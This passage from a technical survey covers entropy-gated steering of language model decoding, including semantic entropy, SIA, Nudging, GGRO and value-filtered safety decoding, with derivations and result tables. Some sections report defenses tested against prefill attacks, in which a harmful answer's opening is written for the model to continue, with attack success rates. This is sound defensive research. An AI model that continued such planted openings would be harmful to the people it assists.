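| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer, all tokens | Tokens per answer, top 20% |
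|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens alone made it substantially worse. The variant again scored higher with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the paper treats this result as less convincing.

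When the model draws token v, the training update changes v's logit in proportion to 1 − q(v) and the logit of every other token u in proportion to −q(u). The average squared size of this change is proportional to 1 − Σq², which is 0.05 for the decisive example and 0.73 for the open one. Low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to training even when they are included. This explains why leaving them out does so little harm, but not why it helps the larger models. Longer answers don't fully explain the improvement either, since the smallest model's answers grew by 37% while its accuracy rose by only half a point.

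Training also left most of the high-entropy positions unchanged. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured entropy over the same set of answers with the 14-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 86.67% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same. A gate set on one version of a model may therefore trigger at mostly the same positions in the next, although its threshold could need adjusting.

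A guide that steers the model at high-entropy steps can influence the result only if the choices there affect whether the model reaches the right answer. These experiments show that they do, but none of them used a guide, so they don't show that a given guide would choose well.

### Entropy in right and wrong answers

High entropy can also be a sign of trouble. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B's right and wrong answers on AIME 2024. The wrong answers had higher entropy, and the gap came mainly from tokens above 0.5 nats, so the paper applies guidance only at high-entropy steps. Guo and colleagues saw a similar difference on their three benchmarks, but they compared the total entropy of each answer, which grows with length. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones during training, so length could account for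 some of that difference.

Neither comparison shows that uncertain steps cause mistakes, because a hard problem can both raise the entropy and make a wrong answer more likely. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would remove most of the effect of difficulty.

These results are in tension with the temperature experiment. Yang and colleagues want to reduce uncertainty at high-entropy steps, while Wang, Yu and colleagues got better scores by increasing it. Both can be right, because a lower temperature narrows the choice towards the token the model already ranked first, while a guide can narrow it towards another token. The guide's choice is an improvement if the guide has information that the model's ranking lacks.

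Entropy also misses some important choices. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) studies an agent that works with several kinds of media over a series of turns, and identifies turns at which it made a critical decision, such as switching from scanning to verification. In 79.2% of those turns, average token entropy was above the average for the whole run. In the other 20.8%, typically on short runs or easy queries, it was the same or lower, so a threshold set at the run's average would have missed those decisions.

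### Different words with the same meaning

Many high-entropy steps involve no choice that affects the meaning. After "The report was", an even split between "long" and "lengthy" gives the same entropy as an even split between "accurate" and "false", because entropy is calculated only from the probabilities and not from what the tokens mean.

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example from a model that judges whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. At one high-entropy step, the model was choosing between "company" and "company's". To find the steps that affect the final answer, the study takes the five highest-entropy positions in an answer and replaces the token at each with the three most probable alternatives, one at a time. The model then writes ten continuations from each replacement. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than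 half the continuations end in a different final answer.

Some connecting words pass this test. In a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the common forks included "but", "if" and "because". In a model that had first learned from human-written explanations, the common forks were closer to the task, such as "different", "not" and "annual". The test needs up to 150 continuations for each answer, which is acceptable in research but far too slow for a gate. It also requires a final answer that can be compared, which stories and advice don't have.

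In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such steps are. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. This gave them a list of planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". Most tokens in these phrases were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase. Wang, Xu and colleagues say many of the other high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation.

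The 10% figure makes entropy look less useful than it is, because planning tokens are rare. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the top 30% by entropy are planning tokens, which is less than 3% of the text. These are more than half of all planning tokens, so planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text, and a high-entropy token is at least 1.7 times as likely as an average token to be one. The list of planning phrases is also incomplete by design, and a choice between two calculations can matter even if no planning phrase introduces it. Entropy is still a weak filter, because most of the steps it selects will not be changes of plan.

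### Measuring entropy over meanings

The same problem appears when researchers measure the entropy of whole answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) started from the idea that a model's answers to a question will vary more from one attempt to the next when it doesn't know the answer. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy as the average of −log p(answer). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the entropy was lower for questions their largest model answered correctly.

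On HumanEval, entropy became a worse predictor of success as the models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different programs that all worked. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models. The decline does not seem to come only from longer programs, whose log-probabilities are summed over more tokens. Another measure of diversity, which averaged over tokens to remove the direct effect of length, also became less useful on HumanEval as models grew.

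Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy as a remedy. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

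Semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

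The missing 0.62 nats measures the choice of wording. The identity that split entropy between the top k tokens and the tail applies here too:

H(answers) = H(meanings) + Σ P(c) H(wordings within c)

For the two ways of saying Paris, the last term is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.62. No term can be negative, so semantic entropy never exceeds ordinary entropy for a given set of answers. The two are equal when every answer has a different meaning.

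Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy.

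This is a clear improvement, although the method depends on how it groups the answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Longer texts are also difficult because resampling a sentence from a biography might produce one sample about the person's family and another about their profession, so the meanings would differ even if the model knew all the facts. For biographies, the method therefore breaks the text into individual claims, generates questions about each claim and measures semantic entropy over the answers.

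Another objection, from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), is that the probabilities of whole answers can change a lot after small perturbations to the model. This applies less to a version of Farquhar and colleagues' method that ignores these probabilities and counts how many samples fall into each group. That version performed about as well as the standard one.

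Semantic entropy is more practical to use once per question, for example to decide whether to show an answer, than as a replacement for token entropy in a gate. The gate would need the model to write several continuations at every step and another model to compare them.

### Not knowing and having many good options

Even an entropy computed over meanings combines two kinds of uncertainty. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing information, as when a model lacks the opening date of a bridge, and aleatoric when it comes from variety in the thing being predicted, as when a story could be set in any of several cities. More knowledge would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

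The standard way to separate them is to compare several models. Suppose two models choose between tokens A and B. If each gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, they agree that either could come next. If one gives A all the probability and the other gives it all to B, they disagree about a question that each treats as closed. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The difference appears when one subtracts the average entropy of the individual models:

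epistemic part = H(average distribution) − average of H(each model's distribution)

This quantity, a mutual information, is 0 when the models agree and 0.69 when they disagree. Kuhn and colleagues did not use it because they wanted a method that works on existing models without changing them. They also note that epistemic uncertainty is hard to estimate, especially for very large models. Semantic entropy is computed from a single model, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty over meanings.

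A single model's distribution can be spread out for either reason. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes semantic entropy as suitable for tasks with several valid answers. That is true if the answers are paraphrases of each other. But if someone asks for a prime number and the model gives 3, 7 and 11 in different samples, semantic entropy is high even though every answer is correct.

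This distinction affects how a guide can help. In each invented example below, the two candidates both have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 nats.

| Text so far | Candidates | Source of the entropy | What a guide can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report was | long, lengthy | Wording | Almost nothing |
| The heroine grew up in | Lisbon, Porto | Several good options | A preference, at little cost |
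| To solve for x, we | factorise, substitute | Choice of method | A better result, if it can predict which method will work |
| The bridge opened in | 1912, 1921 | Missing knowledge | The right date, if it has that information |

The rationale for steering at high entropy best fits the example of the heroine's city, where either token is fluent and acceptable, so steering toward the user's preferences doesn't make the text worse. In the bridge example, both dates are fluent, but at least one is false. A reward model trained to judge politeness would still give the two dates slightly different scores, and a large β would turn that meaningless difference into a strong preference for one date.

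The guide's scores help with some of these cases. If they are almost identical across the candidates, V is close to zero and the step can go ahead without steering, as it should for "long" and "lengthy". But the method has to run the guide to find this out, which uses some of the computation that an entropy gate is meant to save. We also can't tell from the scores whether a preference for 1912 over 1921 comes from knowledge or noise.

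The balance between these cases probably depends on the kind of text. Guo and colleagues warn that in dialogue and other open-ended writing, high entropy often reflects stylistic freedom rather than a decision that affects correctness. This weakens the case for using entropy to find reasoning errors there, but it is an advantage for a guide that represents taste or tone, because such a guide is supposed to make stylistic choices.

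## Steering only where entropy is high

An entropy gate is a rule that lets the guide act only at uncertain steps. At each step:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution, and the decoder computes the entropy H.
2. The decoder compares H with a threshold τ.
3. If H is at or below τ, the decoder draws the next token from the base distribution and doesn't run the guide.
4. If H is above τ, the guide scores the candidates and the decoder draws from the exponentially tilted distribution.

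With τ = 1 nat, the gate stays shut in the decisive example, where entropy is 0.146 nats, and opens in the open-ended one, where it is 1.343 nats. If the gate opens at 20% of steps and the guide scores 10 candidates each time, the guide makes an average of two calls per token instead of ten.

The rule is useful only if high entropy marks the right steps to steer. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* tests this with an unusually good guide, a copy of the base model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. The base model solved problems by greedy decoding, but wherever its entropy exceeded 1.2, the copy's top token replaced its own. This matched the copy's accuracy exactly for one of four model pairs, came close for another, and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. Entropy exceeded the threshold at only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens.

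The two models preferred different tokens at about 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Inserting random alternatives at those positions did no better than leaving the base model alone, so the choice of token matters as well as the position. Inserting the copy's token at every disagreement reproduced the copy's accuracy exactly, but greedy decoding guarantees this because the two texts are then identical. The gated version is more informative because it chose positions without consulting the copy. It is still a best case because the guide had trained on this kind of problem. A reward model that scores general preferences has much less information about which token leads to a right answer.

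### Sparse Inference-time Alignment

Hu and colleagues use the gate to steer towards human preferences, and call their method Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA). They steer with a value model that is the same size as the base model, or smaller when the base model is large. They trained it on about 117,000 prompts with responses scored by an open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

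A value model has to score every unfinished prefix of a response, but the reward model supplies only one score, R, for the whole. The usual solution is to give every prefix that same target. For a response of n tokens, the loss is then

(1/n) Σ (V(t) − R)²

where V(t) is the predicted value after t tokens. Hu and colleagues found that models trained this way give almost constant values after the first few tokens, which is useless for choosing between candidates. Their replacement requires only the average prediction to match:

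((1/n) Σ V(t) − R)²

They tested the difference by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through 200 ordinary responses. A value model based on Qwen3-1.7B scored the phrase 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text with the new loss, and 1.3 below with the old loss. The old loss did better only when the phrase came at the very start.

The new loss is harder to justify in theory. Given unlimited data, the old one would teach the model the average reward that follows each prefix, which is the definition of a value. The new one doesn't determine individual values, because raising one prediction and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. But it worked better in practice when Hu and colleagues steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B, raising the score on harmful requests from 12.99 to 16.25 and the score on everyday instructions from 3.13 to 5.53.

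### Choosing which steps to steer

Hu and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when the value model acts. They varied each rule's threshold, which shows how the rules perform when the value model steers the same share of tokens under each.

| Gate | Opens when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random draw falls below a set probability | Worse than entropy in every setting |
| Position | The token is among the first w | Competitive on harmful requests when few tokens are steered, but soon levels off, and gets worse on everyday instructions |
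| Attention | The model has just drawn on text further back than usual | Less consistent, and sensitive to the share steered |
| Entropy | H exceeds τ | Best almost throughout |

The random gate is the important control because if entropy gating helped only by reducing the amount of steering, a random gate that opened equally often would work as well. Hu and colleagues also tried the ratio of the current entropy to the previous step's, which picks out sudden rises, but plain entropy worked better. The comparison used two small models and 100 prompts from each of two datasets, so it provides little evidence about large models.

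The position gate does well on harmful requests because the first words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. Hu and colleagues found that the points where the entropy gate opened clustered near the start of responses to harmful requests but were spread more evenly over everyday answers. The entropy gate therefore selected early tokens where they mattered, without a rule about position.

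The main experiments covered Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts were 330 harmful requests (the HEx-PHI dataset), 805 everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For nearly every model, the best score came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more tokens than that brought no gain or made the answers slightly worse. This comparison slightly favours sparse steering, because its best threshold was chosen using the test results, while steering every token has no threshold to choose.

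Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 sampling, in which the model writes eight full answers and the value model picks one. Hu and colleagues estimate that SIA needs about a quarter as much computation. When they combined the two methods, sampling with SIA was 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than sampling without it at equal quality, although keeping the value model loaded roughly doubled memory use.

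The best threshold was close to 1.0 for different models and for all three kinds of prompt. That is about 2.7 effective candidates if the logarithms are natural, as they are in most software. The share of tokens above the threshold varied much more. Harmful requests raised the models' entropy, so the same threshold steered more tokens for them than for everyday instructions. A fixed threshold is more practical than a fixed share because it adjusts the amount of steering to the prompt.

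### Guidance strength and the entropy rebound

Steering every token with a higher β made everyday answers worse, but with a gate the models could be steered at a higher β and scored better. The decisive example shows why. Its leading token is 4 logits ahead of the second. At β = 1, the guide has to score the second token 4 points higher than the first to close that gap, which a small error is unlikely to do. At β = 4, a 1-point difference is enough. A gate at 1 nat removes this danger at any β because it turns the guide off at that step.

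Hu and colleagues also measured average entropy after steering. Moderate sparse steering lowered it toward the level of the official instruction-tuned models. But entropy rose again when they steered too many tokens or steered too hard. They call this an "entropy rebound" and attribute it to the guide overwriting steps where the base model had been nearly certain.

The tilt can raise or lower entropy. Suppose the guide gives the second candidate a score of 1 and the others 0, with β = 4. In the open example, entropy falls from 1.34 to 0.23 nats because the tilt concentrates probability that the base model had spread over several tokens. In the decisive example, it rises from 0.15 to 0.72 nats because the tilt makes the second token about as likely as the first. Steering more tokens means including more steps like the decisive one. It may also affect later steps, since an unlikely token leaves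 the base model with unfamiliar text to continue.

A fall in entropy isn't evidence of better answers, because the tilt concentrates the distribution whether or not the guide favours the right token. As β rose from 0.5 to 4, entropy kept falling, while the quality scores often levelled off or declined.

### Who judged the answers

Most of these scores come from a reward model, not people. This judge and the model that supplied the training scores both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so their scores may differ from people's judgments in the same ways, although the two have different base models and Hu and colleagues describe the judge as independent. As a check, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 10 for 100 prompts from each of two datasets.

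| Base model | Harmful requests: unsteered | Every token | SIA | Everyday instructions: unsteered | Every token | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

GPT-4o's scores show that steering helps a great deal on harmful requests, but not that the gate improves the result there. Steering every token scored slightly higher than gated steering for two of the three models, and for all three according to the reward model. On these requests, the gate gets nearly the same result with less computation. On everyday instructions, gated steering scored higher with all three models, though only Qwen3-4B gained more than 0.2 points. This fits the earlier argument about fluency, since a forced token can do more harm to an everyday answer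 than to a refusal.

### Other triggers and other guides

Four other methods also use a gate but change the trigger, the guide or both. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a small instruction-tuned model supplies a word whenever a large base model is uncertain. BlendIn, from *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), instead mixes the two models' distributions at such steps. GGRO, from *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), derives the inserted token from a reward model rather than a second language model. Yang and colleagues use the base model as its own guide by giving it a discouraging prompt.

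| Method | Trigger | Action | Share of tokens | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Top probability below 0.3 or 0.4 | Small aligned model writes one word | About 10% | Llama-2-70B, average of 11 benchmarks: 33.8 → 57.9 |
| BlendIn | Top probability below 0.4 | Weighted average of both distributions | 10–35%, measured for Nudging | Llama guided by Qwen, school mathematics: 0.29, the same as Nudging |
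| GGRO | Entropy above about 1.5 | Inserts the token that the reward gradient favours, then rewrites the passage | 9.7% | Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B: 54.0% → 26.2% |
| Selective guidance | Entropy above 0.5 | Pushes away from the distribution under a negative prompt | 21.8% | DeepSeek-R1-7B, average of six benchmarks: 61.7 → 71.0 |

The scores can't be compared with one another, because the models and tests differ.

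A base model, which has only been pretrained, can often answer a question but spreads its probability over many ways to begin the reply. Nudging uses a small instruction-tuned model to supply words where a large base model's top probability is low. Fei and colleagues looked for positions where the top token of an instruction-tuned version of the base model was not among the base model's own top three. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at more than 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions. Most of the words the small model supplies are openings and transitions, such as "Sure" or "So, let's", and the large model writes most of the content.

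The results depend on this division of labour. On a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and its small guide 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. Two models that both lacked the skill could hardly have done so well together, so the large model could evidently do the task but didn't respond to the instruction in a usable way. Gains this large are therefore unlikely with a base model that already follows instructions. Nudging adds only about 15% to the running time when the software reuses earlier computations.

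Nudging's trigger is stricter than SIA's. If no token has a probability above 0.4, the entropy is at least 1.05 nats, which is the value for probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Every step that triggers Nudging at 0.4 would therefore also pass SIA's threshold of 1.0, but some steps that pass SIA's threshold would not trigger Nudging. In the earlier example of a character's name, the leading name has 48.7% of the probability and the full entropy is 4.22 nats, so only SIA would steer.

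**BlendIn.** Gan and colleagues tested Nudging on nine models from three families and found that some pairs of base and guide models did worse than the base model alone. On three of six benchmarks, the pairs with the most interventions had significantly lower scores. They attribute this to a chain reaction in which a bad word from the guide lowers the base model's confidence, which triggers another intervention. The correlation doesn't establish this explanation. When they stopped all guidance after it reached 15% of tokens, accuracy fell for all four pairs, in one case from 0.67 to 0.58, so too many interventions seem to be a symptom of a poor guide rather than the cause of the poor results.

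BlendIn tries to limit the damage by weighting the guide according to its confidence. Let g be the guide's top probability and b the base model's. The guide's weight is

α = g/(g + b) + 0.1 × (the base model's probability for the guide's top token)

capped at 1. The decoder averages the two distributions with weights α and 1 − α, then takes the most probable token. If g = 0.9, b = 0.3 and the base model gives the guide's token 0.1, then α is 0.76.

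This usually selects the same token as Nudging. Suppose each model gives the other's top token almost no probability. The guide's token then gets αg and the base model's gets (1 − α)b. Their ratio is (g/b)², so the guide's token is selected whenever the guide is the more confident of the two. This will usually be the case, because the gate opens only when b is below 0.4. A different token is selected only if the guide is less confident than the base model or also gives the base model's top token substantial probability.

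The results fit this calculation. Gan and colleagues report gains of up to 50% on samples of 100 prompts, but the 50% gain is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, or five more prompts. On the full test sets, six of nine comparisons were tied to two decimal places, and the largest gain was 0.02, well within the margin of error. The safety scores are also hard to interpret, because one pair scored 0.10 with Nudging on the sample and 0.90 on the full set. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the two evaluations must have differed in some other way.

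GGRO, by Lin and Zhang, uses a reward model to choose tokens during generation as well as to rate finished candidates. A network's gradient shows how its output would change if its input changed slightly, so one backward pass through the reward model estimates how every possible replacement token would affect the reward. At each uncertain step, GGRO inserts the token with the highest estimated reward, and the base model then continues until the next uncertain step. GGRO repeats this a few times for each passage and keeps the version that the reward model scores highest.

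Lin and Zhang tested the method against attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. Attacks succeeded 26.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% when the reward model chose the best of 64 complete answers. The gradient contributed a lot to this result. In an ablation, replacing the inserted tokens with ordinary samples raised the success rate from 26.0% to 38.0%. On a smaller model with a weaker reward model, the full method reduced the success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

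They also replaced entropy with Nudging's trigger, and attacks then succeeded 32.0% of the time. Accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks fell by 4 and 1.6 points. This is some evidence that entropy is the better signal, although the two triggers may not have fired equally often, which would affect the comparison.

**Selective guidance.** Yang and colleagues adapt classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The model computes two distributions for the next token, one from the ordinary text, p, and one after the words "OUTPUT ERROR" have been added, p⁻. The method then exaggerates the difference:

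log p′(v) = log p(v) + 0.5 (log p(v) − log p⁻(v)) + a constant

This is the exponential tilt with β = 0.5, where a token's reward is how much less likely it becomes after the error message. The method needs no reward model, and computing the second distribution reuses nearly all the work done for the first.

Guiding every token raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's average over six benchmarks from 61.7 to 65.2, but guiding only 21.8% of tokens raised it to 71.0. For Qwen3-32B, guiding every token lowered the average from 88.7 to 86.0, while guiding 13.1% raised it to 89.7. Yang and colleagues also tested guidance only at low-entropy steps. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance, 78.3% with guidance only at steps with entropy above 1.5, and 71.7% with guidance only at steps at or below 1.5. This supports leaving confident steps alone, although the two guided conditions also differed in how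 many tokens they guided, with about 2% guided in the high-entropy condition and nearly all the rest in the low-entropy one.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with the content of the guidance. DeepSeek-R1-7B's largest improvement, from 29.3% to 51.5% on a set of difficult science questions, came after greedy decoding had left it repeating itself. Almost any disturbance might free a model from such a loop. Yang and colleagues found that even a meaningless prompt such as "apple" beat no guidance, although "OUTPUT ERROR" did better. The AIME scores are also noisy. Each averages eight attempts at 30 problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points. One model gained 5 points when the gate opened at only 0.01% of tokens, which could easily be chance.

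The entropy thresholds in these experiments range from 0.5 to 2, partly because some interventions change the output more than others. Selective guidance shifts the logits slightly, which has little effect when the model is confident. GGRO inserts a token to which the base model might assign very low probability, so there is more reason to use it only when entropy is high.

### When the model is confident and wrong

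An entropy gate stays shut when the base model is confidently heading for a bad answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime and the reply's first token has the decisive distribution, with "Sure" at 97%. The entropy is only 0.146 nats, and the top probability is also too high to open any of the gates described so far. The guide might have given "Sure" a very bad score, but it isn't consulted. Hu and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later on.

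How much it matters depends on the model. The harmful requests in their experiments raised entropy, which is why the gate worked well on them. A model trained to comply might show no such hesitation. Lin and Zhang's experiments with different thresholds give a more direct indication, on 100 harmful requests:

| Entropy threshold | Tokens inserted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
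| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 added many interventions but stopped only one more attack, so steering at steps with entropy between those values evidently contributed little. But a quarter of the attacks still succeeded at the lowest threshold, and the experiment can't show whether steering at steps with entropy below 0.5 would have stopped them.

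The alternative is to steer when the text looks likely to turn out badly, whatever the entropy. Einbinder and colleagues do this in value-filtered decoding. Their value model is a small network that uses the base model's hidden state to estimate V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from the current text. The decoder draws a token from the base distribution and accepts it if V, with that token added to the text, is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again. If all the draws fail, it takes the one with the highest V.

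The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the method doesn't favour a very safe token over one that is safe enough. Among all distributions that exclude tokens below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, −log Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Excluding the leading token gives a divergence of 0.43 nats in the open example and 3.62 in the decisive one. This is still a large change when the model is confident, but the filter makes it only when the token's predicted outcome falls below c.

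### A limit on unnecessary interventions

Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe anyway. They prove a limit on how often unnecessary interventions happen, assuming V is exact. Let p be the probability, before the first token, that the base model's response to a prompt will be safe. The proof works by tracking the odds of an unsafe outcome, (1 − V)/V, over the course of responses that end safely.

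Among those responses, a next token v appears with probability π(v)V(v)/V, where π(v) is its ordinary probability, V(v) is the value after adding it and V is the current value. This is Bayes' rule, which favours tokens that make a safe ending more likely. The average odds at the next step are then

Σ [π(v)V(v)/V] × [(1 − V(v))/V(v)] = Σ π(v)(1 − V(v))/V = (1 − V)/V

The last step holds because V is the average of V(v) under π. The odds therefore have no tendency to rise or fall in responses that end safely. A quantity that is never negative and stays level on average can't often become very large. Ville's inequality makes this precise: the chance of its ever reaching m times its starting value is at most 1/m. The odds start at (1 − p)/p, and V drops below c when they exceed (1 − c)/c, so

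P(unnecessary intervention) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

If the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time and c is 0.2, the filter disturbs at most 2.8% of the model's safe responses. If the model answers safely only half the time, the limit rises to 25%. For a range of prompts, the limit is the average of the per-prompt limits, taken over the safe responses.

A real value model makes errors, so the proof no longer holds. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate set of safe responses to choose c so that the filter would interrupt at most a target fraction of them. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to that target. Entropy gates have no comparable guarantee, because a threshold on H limits how often the guide acts but not how often it acts unnecessarily.

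The filter is also robust to errors in V, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to V and compared the filter with controlled decoding, which uses the exponential tilt. The filter's responses were harmless more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. Without added noise, 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5% of the filter's responses on three datasets were harmless, compared with 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% for the tilt and 84%, 76% and 86% for the base model.

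Those results came from a test with loose targets, which allowed the filter to interrupt 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, although an interruption may change only one token. The Llama model that labelled the training data also judged the final responses, so the filter was evaluated by the same standard of safety it had learned.

### What each gate misses

The filter can detect a confident mistake without being able to correct it. If the leading token in the decisive example is the unsafe one, ten independent draws will all produce it 76% of the time, leaving the fallback nothing else to choose. An even chance of drawing a different token would require 26 draws. Scoring the k most probable tokens directly would avoid this problem but require evaluating each of them.

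A value model also detects only what its labels cover. In the earlier example of a bridge that opened in either 1912 or 1921, both dates are safe, so a safety filter accepts whichever one the base model draws. An entropy gate would at least identify the step as uncertain if its threshold were below 0.69 nats, the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. SIA's threshold of 1.0 is too high for that. Nudging would also miss the step, because each date has a probability of 0.5, above Nudging's cut-off of 0.3 or 0.4. A threshold tuned to find steps with three or more plausible tokens will miss every two-way choice, even though these choices can matter as much as any other.

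## Making steering, temperature and search grow with entropy

With a threshold of 1 nat, an entropy gate steers at full strength when entropy is 1.01 and not at all when it is 0.99. The strength could instead rise gradually with entropy. How much this helps depends on the exponential tilt, which already moves an uncertain distribution much further than a confident one even when β is constant.

### What a fixed strength already does

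Let Z(β) = Σ p(v) exp(β r(v)) be the divisor that makes the tilted probabilities p′(v) sum to 1. Differentiating its logarithm gives the average reward under the tilted distribution:

d log Z/dβ = Σ p(v) r(v) exp(β r(v)) / Z(β) = Σ p′(v) r(v) = E[r]

Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives

dE[r]/dβ = Σ p′(v) r(v)² − (Σ p′(v) r(v))² = Var(r)

The average reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance of the guide's scores, weighted by each token's current probability. When one token has almost all the probability, this variance is close to zero unless the scores are very large.

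If the guide gives the second candidate a score of 1 and the others 0, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is the second candidate's probability. At β = 0, the variance is 0.018 in the decisive example and 0.204 in the open one, so steering starts out almost 12 times as effective in the open example.

The tilt adds β to the second candidate's logit, so this candidate becomes the most likely once β exceeds the gap between the top two logits. That gap is 0.2 in the open example and 4 in the decisive one, so at β = 1 greedy decoding changes its choice only in the open example. The table gives the second candidate's probability at several strengths, including two that depend on the entropy H.

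| Strength | Decisive: β | Second candidate | Open: β | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 28.5% |
| β = 1 | 1 | 4.7% | 1 | 52.0% |
| β = H | 0.15 | 2.1% | 1.34 | 60.4% |
| β = 4 | 4 | 49.8% | 4 | 95.6% |
| β = 4H | 0.58 | 3.1% | 5.37 | 98.8% |

The built-in protection weakens as β grows, because the variance depends on the tilted distribution rather than the original. A confident step therefore changes little under weak steering, then rapidly as β increases. In the decisive example, the variance rises from 0.018 to 0.25 at β = 4, where the top two candidates are equally likely.

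Liu and colleagues measured this pattern in looped transformers, where the guide's score for a token is the token's final logit minus its logit after the first pass. They sorted the questions of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, into fifths by how far the best option led the next. A fixed strength of 0.5 raised accuracy by 6.4 to 13.3 points in the fifth with the narrowest lead, depending on the model, and by at most 0.4 points in the fifth with the widest.

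One question was which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. The model's final score for "an earthquake" was less than 0.01 higher than its score for "a tornado", the correct answer. But between the first pass and the last, the tornado's score had risen by 0.90 and the earthquake's by only 0.32, so pushing the scores further in the same direction put the tornado ahead.

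### What an entropy weight adds

Setting β = H instead of β = 1 changes how much higher the guide must score the second candidate for it to overtake the first. The required margin rises from 4 points to 27 in the decisive example and falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the open one.

The extra protection doesn't change the greedy choice if the guide's scores differ by only a point or two, since the tilt alone would leave the decisive example's top token in place. It matters when the scores are badly scaled, or when a reward model gives an extreme score to an unfinished sentence unlike anything in its training data. A preference of 10 points overturns the decisive example at β = 1 but not at β = H. As with a gate, the drawback is that the protection also applies when the model is confidently wrong and the guide's preference is correct, so the guide still needs a 27-point preference to change the token.

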